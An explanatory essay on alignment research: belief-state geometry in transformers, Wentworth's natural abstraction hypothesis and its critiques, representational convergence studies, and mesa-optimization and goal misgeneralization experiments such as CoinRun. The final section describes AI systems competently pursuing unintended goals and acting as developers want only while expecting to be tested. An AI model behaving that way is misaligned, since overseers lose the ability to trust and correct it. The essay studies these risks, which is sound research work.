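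Shai and Riechers both doubted at first that the theory applied to transformers, because belief updating is a loop and a transformer passes information forward through its layers without one. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a co-author, thought computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety, and Riechers at first thought he sounded like a crazy person. Riechers changed his mind when he saw that the relevant steps run along the text, from one token to the next. According to AXRP, he and Shai started talking in about late 2023, and their first result was online in April 2024. The theory had taken decades to develop, but their network was small enough that training it should take only hours on one GPU.

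### The predicted fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated the training data for *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. With their settings, Mess3 stays in the same state at each step with probability 0.9. It then has a 0.85 probability of emitting the symbol that matches its state.

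A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Seeing a symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, warped copy of itself, pulled toward one corner. The three possible symbols give three copies, sequences of two symbols give nine smaller ones, and continuing this way produces a fractal. The team picked Mess3 because an intricate fractal is unlikely to appear by accident.

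Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and roughly 140,000 weights only to predict the next symbol from up to ten earlier ones. They calculated the optimal belief after every possible sequence, then used linear regression to recover that belief from the activations. This regression is a linear probe that outputs numbers instead of a yes or no. The activations, projected onto a plane by the probe, reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

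A probe with enough weights can fit almost anything, which was a problem for CCS. Here the regression had 195 parameters and 88,572 sequences to fit. It did about as well when the team fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, it placed every point at the center of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it.

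The result first appeared in a blog post of the same title that Shai published in April 2024. In the comments, John Wentworth suspected that the fractal was largely an artifact of the plotting method. Shai answered that the plot was just a linear projection of the activations, and Wentworth withdrew the objection. Wentworth and a colleague then calculated the fractal themselves, but its three parts did not overlap the way they did in the post. The results differed because the post had left out the parameter values. The prediction was specific enough for outsiders to notice this omission, which is true of few claims about what a model believes.

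### Beliefs or next-token predictions?

Another commenter raised a more serious problem. In Mess3, the chance that the next symbol is the one that goes with state 1 is

0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1).

Simple arithmetic recovers the belief from the probabilities of the next symbol, which are all the network is trained to output. The same is true of the two-state machine, where the chance of a 0 is 0.3 + 0.5 × (belief in A). The fractal therefore cannot show whether the network tracks the hidden state or only represents its next prediction. An undistorted fractal was not quite guaranteed, because the output layer needs the logarithms of the probabilities, but it is weak evidence that the network has a model of the world.

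The 2024 paper therefore relies on a second process, called RRXOR, which emits two random bits, then their XOR, and starts again. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and so does one who knows that the second comes next. Their beliefs still differ, because the second observer is one step closer to the XOR, which will be completely predictable. An optimal observer of RRXOR passes through 36 different beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit.

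Shai and colleagues measured the distance in the network between every pair of beliefs. The theoretical distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while the distances between next-token predictions explained only 31 percent. This means the network keeps distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. The plot of these distances is less pretty than the fractal but much better evidence. Its weakness is that the regression used activations from all the layers together and had far fewer possible sequences to fit, because every third bit is fixed. The shuffling control was also run on Mess3, not on this process.

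The team needed all the layers because no single layer contained the full geometry. In AXRP, Shai said they hadn't been looking for this, but the theory explains part of it. Nothing after the last layer can use a distinction that doesn't affect the next token, so the network can drop it. The theory doesn't explain why a linear regression works, because it implies only that the information must be somewhere in the network. Someone had even set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

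### A different fractal in the middle of the network

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and looked at the activations halfway through the layer. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. A small feedforward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. The activations formed the predicted fractal after the MLP, but a different fractal between attention and the MLP.

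The explanation is that attention cannot update a belief step by step. It handles all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions, and what each token contributes cannot depend on the tokens around it. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what Bayesian updating becomes under this restriction:

constrained belief = *π* + Σ [Pr(current state | one token) − *π*],

where *π* is the belief before seeing anything and the sum runs over the tokens seen so far. In the two-state example, a 0 that has just appeared raises the belief in A by 0.182, and its effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with every further step. For a run of zeros, the two kinds of belief drift apart:

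| Zeros in a row | Full belief in A | Constrained belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The sum counts each zero as if it were the only evidence, so it is too high. After four zeros it exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability. In the trained networks, the MLP transforms the constrained shape into the correct one.

For Mess3, the shrinking factor is 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. Attention to a token *n* steps back should therefore fall off as (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, and in the trained networks it did. When *x* is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative because the machine is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to either of the others. A token's influence should then switch sign with every step. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because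 attention weights cannot be negative, and networks with one head did learn an incomplete geometry and predict worse. In networks with two heads, the heads pushed in opposite directions and the network reached the predicted solution.

The team had already seen the unexpected fractal and the decaying attention when they derived these equations, so neither counts as a prediction. The need for a second head is better evidence because the equations imply it without having been built to explain it. The match is close only when the symbols are moderately informative about the states, and there is still no equation for what the MLP does. Even so, looking at the middle of a small network gave computational mechanics a way to account for the limits of attention. In the 2024 interview, Shai had said they didn't have such a theory but could vaguely imagine one.

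### What the theory covers now

Simplex (2025), a progress report from the organization that Shai and Riechers founded, extends the theory to training data from several sources. A predictor must then infer both which source it is seeing and that source's state. For example, the sources might be 29 coins whose chances of heads are evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30, and the coin being tossed might be the fair one. An ideal predictor's expected loss on the first toss is 1 bit. If that toss is heads, the predictor favors coins biased toward heads, so its expected loss on the second toss rises to about 1.07 bits. The loss returns to 1 bit only as evidence builds up. Transformers trained on such mixtures behaved the same way. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai describe how each source has its own shape in the activations, and how that shape grows or shrinks with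 the evidence for that source.

The other extension in the Simplex report concerns data that would require an HMM with infinitely many states. A different kind of generator, mathematically similar to a quantum system, can produce the same data using only a few numbers, and networks trained on the data formed this generator's compact geometry. The "belief" these networks track is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, and it need not be a list of probabilities over states.

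The 2024 paper suggested that a perfect predictor needs about as many dimensions in its residual stream as the source has states, and no model has nearly enough for natural language. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The networks used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned to track them separately first, although this made their predictions worse. However, each belief in these data corresponds to exactly one next-token prediction, so these experiments, unlike the one with RRXOR, cannot distinguish representing beliefs from representing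 predictions.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did the same for two agents that respond to each other. Their transformers kept a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied, although this did not work for every process they tried. They also proved that any pair of intertwined sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so being able to describe a system this way is not evidence that it contains two agents. The description can still provide a more compact representation.

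### What researchers have found in language models

All of these networks learned from artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used six open models, with up to nine billion weights, that had learned from ordinary text. Without training the models further, they gave each one a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by an HMM, such as a long string of F, Q and V. A linear regression on the activations at the best layer recovered the optimal beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief shifted the model's predictions to match it, but inserting a random one did not.

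Balcells and colleagues designed three new families of HMMs in which beliefs contain more than the next-token prediction, so that the two could be told apart. In two of the families, a regression recovered the beliefs more accurately from the activations than from the true next-token probabilities. In the third, this held for only about half the settings. But the regression also scored surprisingly well on letters that depended at most on the previous letter, so the probe itself inflates the scores. The team had also selected HMMs that the models predicted well. In the theory, a model keeps the extra information because it influences predictions beyond the next token, but the team could not establish whether it does.

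In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) came closer to real language by having one model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable nudged it in one of eight directions. The variable moved between neighboring positions on a ring, staying at each for about twenty tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on this text, and a regression recovered the optimal belief about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text where the variable could jump anywhere reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit comes from recognizing the current direction in the text, and knowing how the variable moves adds only about 0.08. As expected, this advantage disappears on text before the first move.

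The remaining step is to look for beliefs that no experimenter designed into the data. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson looked for groups of features that formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found 13. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least some of the text. None of three random groups passed this test. Only one of the five also gave clearer results than the random groups when Levinson pushed the activations toward a corner. Its corners seem to stand for the first, second and third person, but a model used as a judge could not reliably recognize the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.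 Language models can form belief geometry for an artificial process in their prompt, but it is still unclear whether they use it for ordinary text.

### What the precise prediction was worth

The early experiments could make progress quickly because the team knew the true HMM and computational mechanics predicted exactly what to look for. Most theories in alignment don't make predictions this precise. Natural abstraction, for example, does not yet predict what shape to look for in a network.

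A precise prediction helps a theory only against rivals that predict something else. The fractal was very unlikely if the activations had no connection to the hidden states, so finding it practically ruled that out. But a network that represented only its next prediction would produce the same fractal, so the detail was almost no evidence against that possibility. The RRXOR result is more useful because the two hypotheses predict different results there.

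That result counts against the view that training on the next token can teach a network only about the next token. It won't satisfy a sceptic who thinks a model of the world must be about things outside the text, because infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, and the data can't distinguish the real one from the others.

Shai and Riechers hope the theory will give researchers a definite standard for testing interpretability tools. But it predicts little about what a system will do with its beliefs, since a network could track the state of the world perfectly while pursuing any goal. In 2024, Shai and Riechers said the theory's extension to systems that take actions was preliminary.

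The theory doesn't solve ELK either. The regression needs the correct beliefs as its targets, and nobody has those where people cannot check the answers. The theory also suggests a further difficulty, because an optimal predictor needs to distinguish two pasts only if they lead to different futures. To predict the camera footage from the diamond vault, it has to anticipate the screen that a thief will put in front of the camera. But if the screen stays there permanently and nothing the camera records afterward depends on where the diamond went, the predictor no longer needs to track the diamond. Even an honest reporter might then find no information about its location in the activations.

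## What happens when the theory is too incomplete to test?

Shai and Riechers could derive the shape they were looking for before they trained a network. John Wentworth had no such prediction in 2021, when he set out to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. He expects this because little information about a system matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Any person or machine predicting the gearbox should therefore track the angle and ignore the atoms.

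If Wentworth's hypothesis is true, alignment becomes much easier. People care about trees, cars and other people, so a developer who wants an AI system to respect human values has to locate these things in the system's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues feared a predictor with alien concepts, but such a predictor would be unusual if the hypothesis holds. Most predictors would have something close to the human concept of a diamond, and the developer would still have to find it.

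In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth argued for the hypothesis from the way children learn words. A baby needs only one or two examples to learn "apple". Even if images were only 10 by 10 black or white pixels, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort them into apples and other things. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining ways, so a child with no prior sense of what a concept looks like would need a label for every image. This is good evidence that people share such a sense, but they also share a brain design, which could explain it. One reader objected that a concept like justice probably depends on human social instincts, and so on accidents of evolution. If so, the hypothesis could hold for trees but fail for some of the concepts that matter most to alignment.

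### Three claims and an experiment for each

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims in the project's introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and proposed a kind of experiment for each.

| Claim | Meaning | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything relevant far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts has few dimensions |
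| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Check whether the summaries from such a simulation match things a person would recognize |
| Convergence | A wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries | Train networks in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter knows, and look for those abstractions inside the networks |

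He expected work on convergence to end in theorems, with experiments showing which theorems to try to prove. The final product would be a "thermometer" for abstractions, a program that takes in any environment and returns the abstractions in it.

A reader complained that the plan didn't explain what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair, since the plan didn't quantify "much smaller" or "a wide variety". But the more immediate problem was that nobody could compute the quantities the experiments were supposed to measure.

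### Why the experiments could not start

The information that one part of a system carries about a distant part is a probability distribution over the states of the distant part, given the state of the first. In a chair, this might be a distribution over the states of some patches of wood in one leg, given the states of some patches in the back. With 100 patches in the leg and ten possible states for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to list. Calculating their probabilities also requires summing over everything that could happen in between, which is a #P-complete problem, and nobody expects an efficient general method for those.

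Wentworth had a method for linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its neighbors plus noise. In a random network of such variables, he compared two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that the information they shared had only about three to ten dimensions. This was mildly encouraging for abstractability. The experiment couldn't test human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. He planned to approximate more realistic systems with linear ones, see what happened, adjust the theory and repeat quickly.

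The plan failed because of chaos, as Wentworth explained in the September 2021 six-month update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. When balls bounce around in a box, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until only conserved quantities, such as the total energy, are still predictable. Wentworth thinks many natural abstractions arise this way, as the information that chaos doesn't wipe out. He had hoped to work out what survives by calculating something like a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which neighboring trajectories separate, in one small region at a time.

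Two invented systems show why this cannot work. In one, a number *x* doubles at every step. In the other, *x* also doubles, but only the part after the decimal point is kept. Near *x* = 0.1, both systems double any small difference, so they have the same linear approximation. But from starting points of 0.1 and 0.6, the first system moves to 0.2 and 1.2, while the second moves to 0.2 in both cases. The second system loses one binary digit of the starting point at every step, so after twenty steps the first six decimal places are gone, while the first system loses nothing. The difference comes from dropping the digits before the decimal point, which happens outside the small region around 0.1. Wentworth made the general point that a chaotic trajectory keeps returning close to where it started, and one has to see the whole loop to know that it does.

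### The theorem he had already abandoned

Wentworth had no quick experiments left to run, so he returned to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". He started from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, because it already describes chaotic systems by a few conserved quantities. He soon worked out that information survives perfectly only when a deterministic constraint carries it, that is, when some quantity is exactly equal in two parts of the system. He dropped this result because it seemed to cover only deterministic relationships, and he wanted results about noisy systems.

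He spent the next two and a half months mainly on extending the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which connects the existence of small summaries to a convenient family of probability distributions. Then, after days of studying a diagram, he noticed that information can only decrease from one layer of it to the next and so must level off, and the condition for leveling off was the one he had dropped.

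He called the result *The Telephone Theorem*, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after *n* whispers. Their mutual information, I(M₀; Mₙ), is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces one's uncertainty about M₀. The argument has four steps:

1. Passing a message on cannot create information about the original, so I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises.
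2. It cannot fall below zero, so it approaches some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each further whisper loses almost nothing.
4. A whisper loses nothing only if there are functions *f* and *g* with f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and this shared quantity carries everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀.

Suppose the message is one random bit and each player flips it with probability 0.1. Its correlation with the original bit is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 at each step.

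| Steps | Correlation with the original | Chance that the bit is still right | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 90% | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 82% | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 66% | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 51% | 0.0001 |

A bit that every player copies exactly still carries 1 bit after twenty steps or a million. Over long distances, information is either almost fully preserved or almost fully lost. The players can be layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the room, or any series of nested boundaries where the inside affects the outside only through the boundary. Different series can give different abstractions. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan gave the example of a house that beams *The Simpsons* from one antenna and the residents' heart rates from another, and Wentworth agreed that which information survives depends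 on the direction from the house.

Information can also survive when no single copy is exact. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first one, then two to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds a random error of about 1 mm. After ten rounds, the error in any one string is typically 3.2 mm and still growing, but the average of all 1,024 strings is off by about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change it. The average is a constraint that becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and Wentworth suspected that all such constraints are averages of some kind.

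The theorem mattered to his project because finding constraints means solving equations, which is often hard but much easier than evaluating the original sums. The functions *f* and *g* also suggested a compact way to store an abstraction.

### What did the failed attempt teach him?

The obstacle to the linear plan was mathematical, and the update reports no measurement that refuted the plan. Since the doubling example takes five minutes, Wentworth could have found the obstacle by thought alone. But he had already thought a good deal about chaos and argued that it produces abstractions, and he still expected local approximations to work for some chaotic systems. He didn't have to ask what information the algorithm would get from a small region until he tried to build it.

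The attempt also led him to want theoretical results that a computer could represent and calculate, which is largely why the Telephone Theorem excited him. The six months produced almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis that minds share concepts.

Wentworth wrote at the end of the update that he felt very close to a program that could extract the abstractions from a simulation. Eleven months later, in *The Pragmascope Idea*, he estimated that the core theory was "80% nailed down", but the program was still a goal.

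### Two reviews of the mathematics

In 2023, alignment researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review that included the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem. They thought the topic was important but found the theorem supported much less than readers had assumed. Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological" in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*. In his summary, all one needs to keep from Mₙ is what it implies about M₀, and one cannot keep losing information forever.

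The most serious gap concerns abstractability. The theorem doesn't imply that summaries are small, although Wentworth had cited it as if it did. If every player copies a million random bits exactly, the theorem still holds, but the "summary" is a million bits long. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited.

The theorem also concerns infinite distances, whereas people use concepts at moderate ones. A gear's rotation matters across the room but not in another galaxy. In the table, half a bit is left after one flip, which is plenty for a useful concept, even though that bit counts as lost under the theorem.

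Mutual information also ignores how hard information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless without the key. Two networks could share every abstraction by this measure while a researcher who looked inside them recognized none. Wentworth agreed that distance and encoding were both problems and said he was working on them. He disagreed that his definitions depend too much on the choice of variables, because he thinks the local structure of physics singles out the right ones. The reviewers doubted this, since physicists often describe particles by their center of mass, which is not local.

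Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the work in the same month. He had independently hoped for a theory like this and thought Wentworth's intuitions were good. But when he tried to apply a later theorem to small examples, he found that it needed infinitely many variables and that its finite versions did not approach the infinite one. There are only finitely many windows, so he could not see how the theorem explained the concept of a window. He thought someone could probably repair it. Wentworth had also planned to use the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, but he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of the connection was wrong, and he put the chance that the claim itself was false at 80 percent.

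The longer review also criticized the lack of a major experiment in nearly two years. Wentworth answered that he ran experiments to learn what the right theory was and didn't need them to convince anyone else. Learning is a good reason to run an experiment by Nanda's standard for exploration. Wentworth had run several. In one, he and a colleague tried to calculate the abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid world, and basically failed.

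He described two others in the comments on *The Pragmascope Idea*. One tested a prediction about two networks of different design that learn the same data perfectly. If a change in the data pushes one network's weights in a direction that hurts its performance most, it should do the same to the other network. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the result depended mostly on a few images that the network got wrong or barely right, and the predicted effect contributed little. Another reader doubted the experiment's design, because two networks that fit the same data perfectly behave alike whatever concepts they contain.

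The other experiment went better. When two image-generating networks produced roughly the same picture, they largely agreed on which small changes to it were possible. Within one network, separate patches of a picture depended on the same few inputs and were otherwise nearly independent, as a rough version of the hypothesis implies. Wentworth called all of this "rough heuristic testing" because he had not carefully derived the predictions from the theory. The failure on digits is therefore almost no evidence against the hypothesis, and the success with pictures is only weak evidence for it.

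### What other researchers measured

Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers had started to measure convergence directly, without a theory of what networks should converge on. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. Part of their evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, they agree more with each other about which items are similar.

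To compute one of their measures, mutual nearest neighbors, they take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they list the ten others whose activations in the vision model are closest to its own, and they do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Unrelated models would score about 1 percent (10/1,023). Other measures are global and compare the entire pattern of similarities, and a common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

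*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why bigger models could appear to agree more even if they don't. The CKA score of two unrelated models grows roughly with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of activations per item and *n* is the number of items. Bigger models have more activations, so their scores rise automatically. Bigger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, and comparing more pairs makes a high best score more likely by chance.

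Their remedy is a shuffling control. They randomly reassign captions to pictures, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the score *τ* that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*,

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.40 and *τ* is 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20.

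They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. For mutual nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors are. Four points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line have the same nearest neighbors as four points at 0, 1, 3 and 100, so models can agree on neighbors without agreeing on distances. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbor measure.

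Critics have also asked what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states one version of the assumption, that a single hidden space generates all pictures and texts and that learning reverses the process. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. They also offer a more definite target, a space in which the product of two events' coordinates matches how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict. But agreement on all those products would be global agreement, for which Gröger and colleagues found little evidence.

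*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs both when a person sees a horse and when they see a cow in the dark, it might represent only horses, or both horses and cows in the dark. We cannot tell which from correlations alone, and measures like CKA are built from correlations. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task, which is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use for beliefs.

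### Is this Wentworth's claim?

The experiments on vision and language models test a hypothesis related to Wentworth's. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among this line of work's outputs, and both hypotheses predict that different networks will be similar inside. But Wentworth's claim is about convergence on particular summaries, the ones that hold the information relevant far away. None of the studies computed those summaries, so none could check whether they are what the models share.

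A low score would not have refuted him either, because he expects minds to learn subsets of the same abstractions. A vision model that tracks color and a language model that tracks politeness could have quite different neighbor lists even if every concept in both is natural. Conversely, two models can agree on neighbors without having any distinct concept that one could point to, and being able to point to a concept is what matters for alignment.

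The data creates a further difficulty because people took the photographs, chose what to put in them and wrote the captions. Two models trained on this data may agree because both absorbed human concepts, whether or not the structure of the physical world also leads to those concepts. Such agreement is reassuring for anyone who hopes to understand language models, but it is weak evidence about minds in general. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the Platonic hypothesis to brains, arguing that whatever pushes models toward an ideal representation should also make them more similar to human brain activity. That comes closer to human-compatibility, although language models learn from text that people wrote. A cleaner test of Wentworth's claim would use a simulated world with no human choices in it, as he proposed in 2021.

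### Natural latents

Wentworth has since replaced the foundation of the theory. As johnswentworth (2023), in *The Lightcone Theorem*, he proposed a better starting point than the Telephone Theorem, and his work with David Lorell now centers on natural latents. A latent is a hidden variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as two pieces of a gear. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

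- Given Λ, the parts are independent. Once the gear's rotation is known, the jiggling of one piece reveals nothing about the other.
- Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Each piece reveals the rotation.

Suppose another mind makes the same predictions about the two pieces but explains them by a different latent, Γ, which also makes them independent. Then Γ must determine Λ, so the other mind's explanation must contain the rotation in some form. If Γ left any doubt about the rotation, looking at X₁ would remove that doubt and so reveal something new about X₂, and the pieces would not be independent given Γ.

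This result is much closer to a theory of convergence than the Telephone Theorem. It covers two minds directly and needs only two parts, so Soares's objection about infinity doesn't apply. Wentworth and Lorell also have versions for conditions that hold only approximately, as they always do in practice. The result still applies only if the world contains variables that meet the conditions. It also guarantees only that Γ determines Λ, and working out Λ from Γ could be as hard as reading an encrypted message.

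An experimenter would also have to decide what in a trained network corresponds to Γ. A transformer has thousands of activations at each layer, and nothing indicates which of them form the variable that makes two parts of the world independent. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that it was not yet clear how to connect the variables in his arguments to the contents of a network. Few people are available to work on this problem, as Shallow Review estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

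## Does a question about goals survive being rewritten as a test?

Wentworth could not yet say which activations in a network make up a concept. It is also hard to say which make up a goal, and some researchers avoided this problem by asking a different question. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had warned that training may produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that the goal may be the wrong one.

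Training is a search that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve a score, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If the resulting network also searches, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and the standard it chooses by its mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective; it comes from training, which keeps whatever has scored well so far. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who plan for other things and may decide not to have children.

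In one toy example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might walk straight to the red objects.

The worry depends on three premises. The search premise is that training sometimes produces networks that search for ways to reach an objective. The ambiguity premise is that several objectives fit the training data equally well, so a network can learn the wrong one. The competence premise is that the network remains skilled in new situations and applies that skill to the wrong objective.

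### What counts as search?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Because this definition depends on what happens inside the system, behavior cannot settle whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. They also distinguish the mesa-objective, which is represented inside the system, from the behavioral objective, which is the goal the system's behavior appears to serve. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in this sense, since its behavior fits the goal of doing exactly what bricks do.

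It is much less clear what search would look like in a trained network. A chess program that examines a million positions is searching. A network layer that scores four possible moves and passes on the highest might be searching or just reacting. Evan Hubinger told AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their real concern is a system that pushes the world toward some coherent but unsafe goal, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A test for search could therefore flag a safe system or miss a dangerous one.

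One response was to keep the question about mechanism and work on understanding what networks compute. This offered little to test in 2019, because nobody could find an objective inside a trained network. The other was to drop search from the question and ask only whether the system, under distribution shift, behaves competently but as if it had a different goal. This failure is now called goal misgeneralization.

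Besides being testable, the behavioral question covers a case that the original definition leaves out. A network made of many complicated habits, without any search, could still competently cause harm in a new situation.

Rewriting the question as a test also has drawbacks. Knowing that a system went wrong in one new situation doesn't explain why, so it gives little help in predicting what the system will do in the next. Behavior also can't distinguish a system that shares its developers' goal from one that acts as they want only while it expects to be tested, which was one of the main worries in 2019. The difference between a wrong goal and a missing skill is also unclear. An agent that runs past a coin may want something else, or it may never have learned to find coins. If an agent's behavioral objective is defined as whatever fits everything it does, no agent can be incompetent, because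 every agent always achieves its objective.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the behavioral test with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the levels varied, so the agent could not memorize a route, but the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, the coin was in a random place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

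An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so the test needs a baseline. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, so it did not ignore the coin entirely.

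"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both describe what the agent did. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The same network also estimates how much reward is still to come, which training uses to improve the choice of moves. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it across 950 images. The network's moves thus pointed to going right as the goal, while its reward estimate pointed to the wall. Both targets were wrong, and the mismatch makes it awkward to speak of "the" goal of the network, even in a purely behavioral sense.

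An earlier look inside a CoinRun agent by other researchers had suggested that, on ordinary levels, the coin raised the agent's estimated reward. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, and the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment on the post that the test levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than jbkjr and Langosco realized. Even so, the comparison is a warning against studying mechanisms only on training data, where the coin and the end of the level are always in the same place.

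The experiment should matter a great deal to someone who doubted that a network could stay skilled while pursuing the wrong target, because one clear case shows that this can happen. It supports both the ambiguity and the competence premise. Someone who already accepted both premises learned little from it. jbkjr and Langosco wrote that the problem "may already seem obvious to many in this community" and that they mainly hoped to convince other machine-learning researchers.

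The experiment is mildly reassuring about how hard the problem is to fix. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels cut the failures to about a third. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But both fixes require the designer to know which feature to vary.

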